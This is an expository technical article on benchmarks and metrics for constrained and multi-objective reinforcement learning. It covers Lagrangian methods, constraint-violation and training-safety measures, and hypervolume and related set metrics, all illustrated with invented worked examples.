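# Benchmarks and Metrics for Constrained and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

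## Constrained and multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what a benchmark of them contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, today usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, though many formulations discount it so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. The formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function.

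A single reward is enough for a game of Go, but many practical tasks have several goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. Two extensions of reinforcement learning deal with such tasks. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each goal its own reward and looks for good trade-offs among them.

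### One task, stated both ways

Take a robot that has to cross a room with hazard zones on the floor. It earns reward for quick crossings, and every time step inside a zone adds one unit of cost. Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released, contains tasks much like this. Suppose the robot has five routes to choose from, with these invented figures per episode:

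| Route | Return | Cost | Return − 0.05 × cost | Return − 0.2 × cost | Return − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 | 60 | 17 | 8 | −10 |
| Along the zones' edges | 17 | 45 | 14.75 | 8 | −5.5 |
| Short detour | 16 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Wide detour | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blundering route | 9 | 30 | 7.5 | 3 | −6 |

The constrained version of the task is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds to the ordinary model a cost function and a threshold $d$, which a person chooses. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

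$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

With $d = 25$, only the two detours are allowed, and the short one is the better of the two because its return is higher. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy with no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth also satisfies it. Ray and colleagues mention stricter limits on the probability of a bad episode, on the expected cost in the worst fraction of outcomes, and on the cost in each state, but their experiments use the average.

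The multi-objective version is a multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. Its reward is a vector with one entry per objective, so the return is also a vector, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the robot, the two entries are the return and the negative of the cost, so that higher is better in both. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The short detour dominates the blundering route (16 against 9 in return, 20 against 30 in cost). No route in the table dominates any of the four routes other than the blundering one, so those four make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Ranking the points on the front requires specifying how much each objective matters,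 which the MOMDP does not do.

### The weighted sum

The usual way to make that statement is scalarisation, which turns the vector into one number, usually a weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ with non-negative preference weights $\mathbf{w}$ that sum to one. Maximising $J_R - \lambda J_C$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight on the cost, gives the same policy as putting a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the return and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the negative cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this rewriting to keep training steps at a steady size. In the table, the straight line scores best for any $\lambda$ below 0.1, the short detour between 0.1 and 0.3, and the wide detour above 0.3.

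The route along the zones' edges never scores best under a weighted sum, although no other route dominates it. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known limit of weighted sums, which cannot select solutions in non-convex regions of the front, where it bends inward. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a result that seems to contradict this, that a weighted sum can reach every point on the front. The difference is whether policies may randomise. If the robot chooses its route at random before each episode, taking the straight line with probability 5/8 and the short detour otherwise, its average cost is 45 and its average return is 18.5, which beats the edge route's return of 17 at the same cost. Once such mixtures are allowed,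 the front no longer bends inward and the edge route is no longer on it. Mixtures are not always acceptable, however, and Hayes and colleagues observe that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

Often nobody knows the right weights before training. An algorithm can then learn a set of policies for different weights, or a single preference-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an extra input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues explain that the algorithm typically draws a new weight vector for each training episode, feeds it to the network and uses the same vector to combine the objectives. After training, a user can change the weights without retraining.

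### The Lagrangian method

A constraint calls for a different procedure, because the designer knows the limit and not the penalty that will enforce it. The Lagrangian method searches for the penalty during training. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right).$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the score as bad as one likes. If the policy keeps within the limit, the least favourable $\lambda$ is zero (or makes no difference) and the score is simply the return. In practice the algorithm repeats three steps:

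1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its return and cost.
2. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and adjust the policy a little in the direction that raises $J_R - \lambda J_C$.
3. Update the penalty weight: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

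In the robot example, suppose that $d = 25$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda$ is initially 0, that there are no coin tosses, and that the robot always finds the best route for the current penalty. The straight line costs 60, which is 35 over the limit, so $\lambda$ grows by 0.035 a round. After three rounds it is 0.105, and the short detour is the better choice. The detour costs 20, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.005 a round until it drops below 0.1 and the robot returns to the straight line. The robot then repeats a cycle of one round on the straight line and seven on the detour. Over the cycle, the average cost is exactly 25 and the average return is 16.5, slightly better than the detour's, but no single round has a policy with those figures.

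Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is a general feature of the method. Under mild assumptions, an agent that keeps updating $\lambda$ while it acts meets its constraints in the long run and comes within a margin proportional to $\eta$ of the best possible return. There is no such guarantee for the policy at the point when training stops. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that the agent learns to do so. They therefore give the policy $\lambda$ as an input and keep updating $\lambda$ after training. A comparison of algorithms can thus depend on when the cost is measured.

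Real policies change gradually instead of jumping between routes, but the swings remain. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks. They explain that $\lambda$ acts as an integral controller because it accumulates past violations in step 3, so its response lags behind the cost. They add a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds when the cost is rising, which gives a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. Solving for the best $\lambda$ in every round would not help. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact answer switches from zero to the largest permitted value as soon as the cost crosses the limit.

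### How the two forms relate

Each fixed penalty is one choice of weights, and training under it approximates one point on the front between return and cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) draws such fronts by training policies under 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10. A constraint instead selects the point on the front where the cost equals $d$. The slope of the front at that point is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. The slope between the robot's short detour and its straight line is 0.1, which is also the penalty at which the two routes tie.

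Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the constraint when the cost represents safety. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training, so a designer may set it too low and get an unsafe agent, or too high and get an agent that learns nothing. Second, safety requirements usually have a saturation point, expressed by the threshold, beyond which a lower cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. They find no standard equivalent in the multi-objective form. This is clearly right for weighted sums, which reward every further reduction in cost at the same rate. Hayes and colleagues, however, also consider non-linear utility functions, which can express a threshold by equalling the return while the cost is within $d$ and some very low number otherwise, so the contrast is between constraints and weighted sums rather than between constraints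 and multi-objective methods in general.

This choice affects scoring. The robot's wide detour is a worse policy than the short one in a constrained comparison with $d = 25$, but in a multi-objective comparison it is a point on the front, and an algorithm that fails to find it leaves the front incomplete.

### Suite, baselines, metric, protocol

A comparison of two algorithms depends on four choices. The task suite supplies the environments with their reward and cost signals. The baselines are particular implementations of existing algorithms with which a new one is compared. The metric turns the outcome of training into a number, such as the average cost in excess of $d$, or hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes a set of solutions dominates. The protocol sets how long each agent trains, how many times each run is repeated with a different random seed (the number that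 fixes the run's chance events), and how much effort goes into tuning.

The parts of a benchmark come separately, although people often use the word for all of them together. Safety Gym provides cost signals but no threshold, because Ray and colleagues think the human designer should choose it. In *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Alegre and colleagues released MO-Gymnasium, a suite of more than 20 environments with vector rewards, separately from MORL-Baselines, a library of more than ten algorithms. A third release contains the results and settings from running the algorithms on the tasks, so that later authors can compare against them without retraining everything.

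The protocol is the least visible part of a benchmark and can easily decide the outcome. In the original Safety Gym experiments, $d$ was 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned against treating the results as the best each type of algorithm could do. The Lagrangian method is sensitive to such tuning. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper behind a successor suite, a high learning rate for $\lambda$ causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence. The scale of the rewards also matters. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by ten, the required penalty became ten times larger, and the unchanged settings behaved as if they had been divided by ten. A baseline that moves to a new suite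 without retuning can therefore lose for reasons largely unrelated to its design. Felten and colleagues list poorly tuned baselines, averages over too few runs and uncontrolled seeds among the field's known faults.

### Language models as policies

The same formulas apply to language models. The policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). There is no simulator to supply rewards, so developers collect human judgements of answers, typically of which of two is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. A cost model trained on judgements of harm can replace the robot's hazard counter. Training then maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the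 model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines both problem forms in this objective by replacing $R$ with a sum in which the goals that can be traded off are multiplied by preference weights and the safety requirements by Lagrange multipliers.

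### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show how well such methods work, and they support different conclusions. Mathematical analysis establishes which differences between policies a metric can detect and which it must miss, regardless of the algorithm, but not how often those misses occur in practice. Controlled experiments in simulators can show that one algorithm beats another on particular tasks under a particular protocol. Studies that vary the seeds, thresholds or settings test whether that ranking holds. Only experiments on language models provide direct evidence about aligning them, but their reward and cost are both learned estimates, so a better score may come from better answers or from the reward model's mistakes.

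## What constraint-violation metrics measure

A simulator produces one cost, $c_t$, for each time step. In Safety Gym's standard tasks it is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of a 1,000-step episode is between 0 and 1,000. Because Ray and colleagues merge all kinds of danger into this one signal, a step in which the robot hits two obstacles has the same cost as a step in which it hits one. Let $C_i$ be the total cost of episode $i$, and $N$ the number of episodes. Most violation metrics are averages of these totals or of their distance from the threshold $d$. Some compare each total with $d$ before averaging and others compare the average with $d$, so they often give conflicting results.

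### Three policies under a limit of 25

The examples use three invented policies, with $d = 25$ and episodes of 1,000 steps. Policy A has a cost of 24 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in nine of every ten episodes and 200 in the tenth. Policy C has a cost of 30 in every episode. In the formulas, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Metric | Formula | A | B | C |
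|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average episode cost | $\hat{J}_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Excess of the average | $\max(0, \hat{J}_C - d)$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Share of episodes in violation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Average excess | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(0, C_i - d)$ | 0 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Average size of a violation | average excess ÷ share in violation | none | 175 | 5 |
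| Tail cost | mean of the worst tenth of the $C_i$ | 24 | 200 | 30 |
| Share of episodes without cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ | 0% | 90% | 0% |

B has the lowest average cost, and only C's exceeds the limit. A has the lowest share of violations and the lowest tail cost. C is worse than B on average cost and share of violations, but better on average excess and tail cost. B is far better than A and C at finishing an episode with no unsafe step, and A is no better than C.

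The excess of the average and the average excess apply the same two operations in a different order. Averaging first lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, which is why B's 200 disappears. The average excess is therefore never smaller than the excess of the average, and the two are equal only if no two episodes fall on opposite sides of the limit. A limit on the average does restrict the tail a little. Since costs cannot be negative, at most a fraction $d/k$ of episodes can have a cost of $k$ or more. With $d = 25$, at most one episode in eight can have a cost of 200 or more, and at most one in forty can be unsafe at every step.

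Policies like B occur in practice. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, and its average cost of 18 per episode would satisfy a limit of 25. The robot did nothing unsafe in 68% of episodes, so the other 32% must have averaged a cost of about 56.

The share of violations has the opposite weakness, because an episode with a cost of 26 counts as much as one with a cost of 1,000. This is a reason to report the size of violations too. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures in its tests of a new controller for the penalty weight. In a task where a simulated car pushes a box, one algorithm with the new controller violated the constraint for 42% of training, with an average violation of 11.7. A different algorithm with a PID controller violated it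 for 52% of training, but with an average violation of 7.3. Their average costs were nearly equal, at 29.2 and 28.4, though the first algorithm's results varied a lot between seeds.

The share of episodes that violate the limit also conflicts with the usual training objective, which constrains only average cost. When higher cost allows higher return, the optimal policy has an average cost of exactly $d$. If its episode costs are distributed symmetrically around $d$, about half of its episodes violate the limit, even though the policy solves the constrained problem perfectly.

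All these figures are estimated from a limited number of episodes, and the estimates are least reliable for policies with rare bad episodes. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a newer suite of simulated robot tasks, averages the cost over 128 evaluation episodes and calls a policy safe if the result is below 25. If B's bad episodes come at random, B would fail that test about one time in five, although its true average is 20. In a test of only ten episodes, it would have a 35% chance of showing no cost at all. Such errors matter because, under the comparison rule that Ray and colleagues propose, every agent that fails the constraint is strictly worse than every agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns.

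### Putting different tasks on one scale

An average cost of 40 may be excellent in a crowded room and terrible in an almost empty one. To average results over many tasks, Ray and colleagues compare each agent with one that ignores safety. They train PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the reward alone and record its cost $J_C^E$ in each environment $E$. The normalised violation of another policy is then

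$$\bar{M}_C = \frac{\max(0,\, J_C - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\, J_C^E - d)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

A score of 0 means the policy is within the limit, and 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as the agent that ignores safety does. Calculating the excess for each training run before averaging over runs and environments prevents unused allowance in one task from offsetting a violation in another. The return and the cost rate (explained below) are also divided by PPO's values.

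The weak point is the denominator. If PPO's cost is 60, policy C scores 5/35, or about 0.14. If PPO's cost is 26, C scores 5. If PPO stays within the limit, the denominator is one millionth and C scores five million, which would dominate any average over tasks. This could easily happen outside Safety Gym. On two of the easiest-level tasks in CRAX, unconstrained PPO ends training within the limit. A simpler scale is $J_C/d$, on which anything above 1 is a violation. It needs no reference agent, but it is undefined when the limit is zero.

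Neither scale makes units of cost equal across tasks. In one task from Tomilin and colleagues, a walking robot's cost grows with the square of how far its foot reaches into a hazard zone. In another, each step spent above a speed limit adds the same cost, however large the excess. The cost limit is 25 in both tasks, but there is no reason to think that 25 units represent the same danger in each.

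### Limits on something other than the average

An algorithm that controls the average cost has no particular reason to do well on the tail. If the tail is what matters, the constraint itself can refer to it. The alternatives that Ray and colleagues mention are chance, CVaR and per-state constraints, and other researchers use almost-sure ones:

- A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes happen: $P\left(\sum_t c_t \ge k\right) \le \delta$, where $k$ is the cost that makes an episode bad and $\delta$ is the permitted probability.
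- A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches a worst-case limit.
- A per-state constraint applies at every point instead of to the total: $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(s,a)] \le d$ for every state $s$, where $a$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ chooses there.
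- An almost-sure constraint permits no unsafe step at all: $P(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } c_t > 0) = 0$.

Only some of these constraints imply others. A tail limit of 25 on the mean of the worst tenth of episodes implies that the overall average is at most 25 and that at most a tenth of episodes exceed 25. B meets both of those conditions but fails the tail limit by a wide margin. A chance constraint that allows 5% of episodes to exceed 25 doesn't limit how far above 25 those episodes can go, so a policy can satisfy it and still break the limit on the average.

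Most of these differences disappear when the cost threshold is zero. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. Wagner and colleagues use this to turn the almost-sure constraint into an ordinary one with $d = 0$. They argue that a positive threshold makes sense for costs such as wear or battery use, but not for collisions with people, where even one is unacceptable. They also argue that a positive threshold confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. When they raised the threshold for existing algorithms from 0 to 15, the policies on easier tasks became much less safe and earned little extra reward. On harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but the policies were clearly less safe.

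This is a good argument for requiring zero cost, but an algorithm trained with that requirement does not necessarily meet it. None of the methods in their comparison came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. An average cost near zero is also still ambiguous. An average of 0.2 may come from one unsafe step in every fifth episode or from 200 unsafe steps in one episode out of a thousand.

Another way to avoid a budget is to treat each violation as a chance of failure. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) let the agent "survive" a step of cost $c$ with probability $e^{-kc}$, where $k$ sets how severe a violation is. They then require a minimum probability of surviving to a random end time. They think a cumulative budget suits fuel or total exposure, while limits on joint torque or the force of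 a footstep apply at each moment, so any unused allowance cannot be saved for later.

If the end time is the end of the episode, the survival probability is the average of $e^{-kC_i}$. With $k = 0.01$, it is 0.79 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.74 for C. If B's bad episode cost 1,000 instead of 200, B's average cost would rise from 20 to 100, but its survival probability would fall only from 0.91 to 0.90, because the agent was already unlikely to survive that episode and its chance of surviving cannot fall below zero. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without limit. Each determines the other if the accumulated cost at the end time follows an exponential distribution. Among the Safety-Gymnasium tasks they examined, this held approximately for two running robots and failed most clearly for a car that has to press buttons.

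Episode totals also do not show when violations occur. A's 24 unsafe steps may be isolated or consecutive, and the difference may be decisive for a machine that overheats or a person under a heavy load. The longest run of consecutive unsafe steps is 1 in the first case and 24 in the second, but it does not measure how serious the violation was at any moment. To measure severity, *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest future value of a function $c(x)$ that is positive whenever the state $x$ is unsafe. Its constraint requires $c(x(\tau)) \le 0$ at every future time $\tau$, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for one unsafe moment. However, the maximum does not measure how long a violation lasts.

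### Scores that combine safety with success

A robot that never moves is usually safe, so violation metrics need a measure of success next to them. Some researchers combine both in one number. Wagner and colleagues report a safe reward, which is the average return after replacing the return of every episode with any cost by zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i\, \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0],$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. If each of the three policies earns 10 in every episode, B scores 9 and the others score 0.

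The formula is misleading when returns are negative, because a violation then improves the score. On one task where a robot pushes a box, an older algorithm had an average return of −1.6 but a safe reward of −1.2, and the difference comes entirely from its unsafe episodes. To limit this problem, Wagner and colleagues print negative scores in red and exclude those methods when marking the best safety results.

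For tasks with a clear goal, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose the safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal and kept within every cost limit:

$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\text{goal reached in episode } i \text{ and } C_{ij} \le d_j \text{ for every constraint } j\right].$$

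Here $C_{ij}$ is the cost of type $j$ in episode $i$, and $d_j$ is its limit. If all three policies always reach the goal, ten episodes give A a count of 10, B a count of 9 and C a count of 0. Girstl and colleagues argue that the count removes the need to decide how much extra cost a higher return is worth. They add that counts stay comparable when hazards move and a longer safe path changes the attainable reward, and that the count is more stable than average cost because it discards extreme outliers.

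That last property helps only if the outliers are noise. If they are the accidents that the constraint was supposed to prevent, the count leaves out the most important information, their severity. B's bad episode would count the same if its cost were 26. The count also depends on speed. In their grid world, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and they compare counts after 500,000 steps, so a faster agent makes more attempts. They therefore also report a safe goal rate, the chance that an attempt succeeds safely.

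### Safety during training and safety of the final policy

Most of the metrics so far can describe a finished policy, but an agent that learns by trial and error may also do harm during training. Whether this matters depends on where it trains. Wagner and colleagues judge only the final policy because they assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, especially for systems that interact with people, because good simulators of human behaviour are hard to build. They recommend counting everything the agent does during training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. The two views can lead to different verdicts on the same algorithm. On a task where a simulated humanoid must keep below a speed limit, Tomilin and colleagues found that three of four algorithms exceeded the cost limit during training,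 although all four met it at the end.

The Safety Gym measure of safety during training is the cost rate,

$$\rho_C = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of time steps}}.$$

For episodes of length $T$, the average training episode was within the limit if $\rho_C\, T \le d$. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $d = 25$, the cost rate must not exceed 0.025. Tomilin and colleagues instead use cumulative violation, which contains only the cost above the limit:

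$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(t_1 - t_0)} \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \max\left(0,\, \hat{C}(t) - d\right) dt,$$

where $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average episode cost of the policy at time $t$, and training lasts from $t_0$ to $t_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the policy was over the limit by half of $d$, averaged over the whole of training.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add measures of how violations begin and end. They compare the average episode cost with the limit once per epoch, a fixed batch of training. Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit, not counting the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs between the start of a violation and the return to the limit, averaged over all violations. Four invented runs of 1,000 epochs show how these measures differ:

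| Episode cost during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | Violation frequency | Time to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0% | no violation |
| Alternates between 0 and 50 every epoch | 0.025 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 epoch |
| 50 in the first half, 0 in the second | 0.025 | 0.5 | 29% | 500 epochs |
| Steady at 37.5 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 100% | never recovers |

The steady run at 25 and the run that alternates between 0 and 50 have the same cost rate, but the steady run has a cumulative violation of 0 and the alternating run has 0.5. However, cumulative violation does not distinguish the alternating run from one that learns to be safe halfway through and stays safe, which most people would much prefer. It is also calculated from average episode costs, so a run with policy B in every epoch would have a cumulative violation of zero.

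Time to safety is the easiest of these metrics to misread because it averages recovery time over violations. A run with a single violation of ten epochs scores 10. Add nine more violations of one epoch each and the average falls to 1.9, so a strictly worse run gets a better score. A violation that never ends has no recovery time, and leaving it out would make the worst runs look better. Belouadah and colleagues partly address these problems by also reporting violation frequency and how much of its return the agent keeps during recovery. Faster recovery is also not always better. Their algorithm makes smaller corrections where the cost is sensitive to policy changes, to avoid overshooting. For a simulated humanoid, recovery took about 6 epochs in such regions and about 2 elsewhere, with almost no loss of return in either case.

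### Whether cost below the limit should count

The choice between cost rate and cumulative violation depends partly on how one interprets the threshold. Ray and colleagues use cost rate, a choice they call "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their main reason is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step, whereas runs with the same cumulative violation can involve very different amounts of harm. In the table, for example, the run at 37.5 has the same cumulative violation as the alternating run but 50% more unsafe steps. They concede that cost rate doesn't penalise large swings, which are clearly undesirable, but consider it the better measure on balance.

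Tomilin and colleagues argue for a second measure without directly arguing against the cost rate. They say that the final result does not show how much violation an algorithm accumulated during training, and that a score of zero on the second measure clearly means the policy stayed within its budget throughout. However, this measure gives all runs within the budget the same score, whether their cost is 24 or 0.

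If each unit of cost is a separate harm, such as a broken vase, units below the threshold are as bad as units above it and all of them should count. If the threshold marks a real tolerance, such as the highest dose of a drug that causes no side effects, only the excess is harmful. The Safety Gym paper is not entirely consistent on this. Its saturation-point argument for constraints implies that only the excess matters, but its comparison rule favors the agent with the lower cost rate when two agents have equal returns and both satisfy the constraint. These positions are consistent only if the threshold is a target for the final policy, while every unsafe step during training is a harm.

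Both measures also divide by the length of training, so longer training can lower them even as unsafe steps accumulate. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 50 per episode for its first 10 million steps and 5 per episode after that. After 20 million steps, its cost rate is 0.0275, above the permitted 0.025. After 100 million steps, its cost rate is 0.0095 and its cumulative violation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, but the number of unsafe steps has risen from 550,000 to 950,000. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for runs of very unequal length, and their rule for ranking safe agents applies only to agents with the same amount of training.

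## What hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility measure

A constraint-violation metric compares one policy with a limit. A multi-objective task has no such limit, and the algorithm usually returns several policies for a user to choose from, so the metric has to score a set of outcomes. The examples use two invented sets, unrelated to the policies with the same letters above. Both objectives are returns, so higher is better:

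- $A = \{(1,5),\ (3,3),\ (5,1)\}$
- $B = \{(4,4)\}$

One set is better than another if it contains, for every point of the other, a point that equals or dominates it, and the reverse is not true. By this test A and B are incomparable. B's point dominates (3,3), but a user who cares about only one objective can get 5 from A and only 4 from B. The usual metrics give these results:

| Metric | A | B | Better score |
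|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0,0) | 13 | 16 | B |
| Hypervolume from (−5,−5) | 88 | 81 | A |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 8 | undefined | none |
| Expected utility, uniform weights | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Maximum utility loss (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Number of solutions | 3 | 1 | A |
| Inverted generational distance (lower is better) | 0.47 | 2.11 | A |

Maximum utility loss and inverted generational distance need a best known front for comparison. Here that front consists of the undominated points from the two sets combined, (1,5), (4,4) and (5,1).

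### Hypervolume and its guarantee

Hypervolume is the volume of the region between a reference point $\mathbf{r}$ and the outcomes in the set $S$:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S;\mathbf{r}) = \mathrm{Vol}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in S}\{\mathbf{x} : \mathbf{r} \le \mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{v}\}\right).$$

With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. Each point of A covers a rectangle that starts at the reference point. These rectangles overlap, so their combined area is easiest to compute in vertical strips. With the reference point at (0,0), the strip from 0 to 1 on the first objective has height 5, the strip from 1 to 3 has height 3, and the strip from 3 to 5 has height 1. The total area is 5 + 6 + 2 = 13. B covers a single square of area 16.

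The main argument for hypervolume is that a better set always scores strictly higher, provided that the reference point is low enough for every solution to count. For example, the combined set of A and B is better than either alone, and it scores higher than both from either reference point, with 18 from (0,0) and 93 from (−5,−5). *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) describes this property as unique to hypervolume and measures based on it. The property also implies that no set can score higher than the complete Pareto front.

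*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) shows that if one set has a higher hypervolume than another, this proves only that the second set is not better than the first. The two may be incomparable, as A and B are. Reporting more metrics of the same kind does not solve this problem. The paper also proves that no finite list of scores, each calculated from one set alone, can show for every pair of sets whether one is better. The proof is a counting argument. No point on a downward-sloping line dominates another, so every collection of points on the line is a possible result, and there are more such collections than finite lists of real numbers. If sets have a maximum size, one number can in principle encode a whole set by interleaving the digits of its coordinates, but that number would not show how much better one set is than another.

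A direct comparison of the two sets avoids the problem. The additive epsilon indicator is the smallest amount that one would have to add to every objective of every solution in $S$ for $S$ to cover another set $T$:

$$I_\varepsilon(S,T) = \max_{\mathbf{t}\in T}\ \min_{\mathbf{s}\in S}\ \max_i\,(t_i - s_i).$$

$S$ is better than $T$ exactly when $I_\varepsilon(S,T) \le 0$ and $I_\varepsilon(T,S) > 0$. For A and B, the indicator is 1 in both directions, so each set falls short of the other by one unit. Hayes and colleagues consider this measure more useful than hypervolume because it can be related to users' utility. If a user's weights sum to one and $I_\varepsilon(S,T)$ is positive, choosing from $S$ instead of $T$ lowers that user's utility by at most $I_\varepsilon(S,T)$.

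### Choosing the reference point

For incomparable sets, the reference point can decide the winner:

| Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 4 | 9 |
| (0,0) | 13 | 16 |
| (−1.5,−1.5) | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| (−5,−5) | 88 | 81 |

From $(-r,-r)$, the hypervolume of A is $r^2 + 10r + 13$ and that of B is $r^2 + 8r + 16$. The coefficient of $r$ is the sum of the set's best values on the two objectives, 5 + 5 for A and 4 + 4 for B. A distant reference point therefore mainly favours sets with good extreme solutions. If the reference point is close, the extreme solutions may add nothing to the score. From (1,1), for example, the points (1,5) and (5,1) cover no area, and A's whole score of 4 comes from (3,3).

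A common rule puts the reference point slightly beyond the worst values found, at

$$r_i = \min_i - \frac{\max_i - \min_i}{10}.$$

*Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) takes the minimum and maximum over the fronts of all the algorithms in the comparison, so that no undominated solution falls outside the region. For A and B this gives a reference point of (0.6, 0.6), and B wins by 11.56 to 7.36. The drawback is that an algorithm's score then depends on which others are in the comparison. If a third algorithm finds (−2, 6) and (6, −2), the reference point moves to (−2.8, −2.8) and A beats B by 48.84 to 46.24, although neither set has changed.

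Hypervolume can also fail to distinguish between weak algorithms, because a solution below the reference point on any objective adds nothing. With the reference point at (0.6, 0.6), the outcomes (0.5, 3) and (−100, 3) both score zero. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) notes that the usual rules cannot prevent this when the gap between algorithms is large. Both that paper and *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) instead apply the formula to the undominated points from a random sample of solutions. Adding a new algorithm to the comparison then no longer changes the scores of the existing ones.

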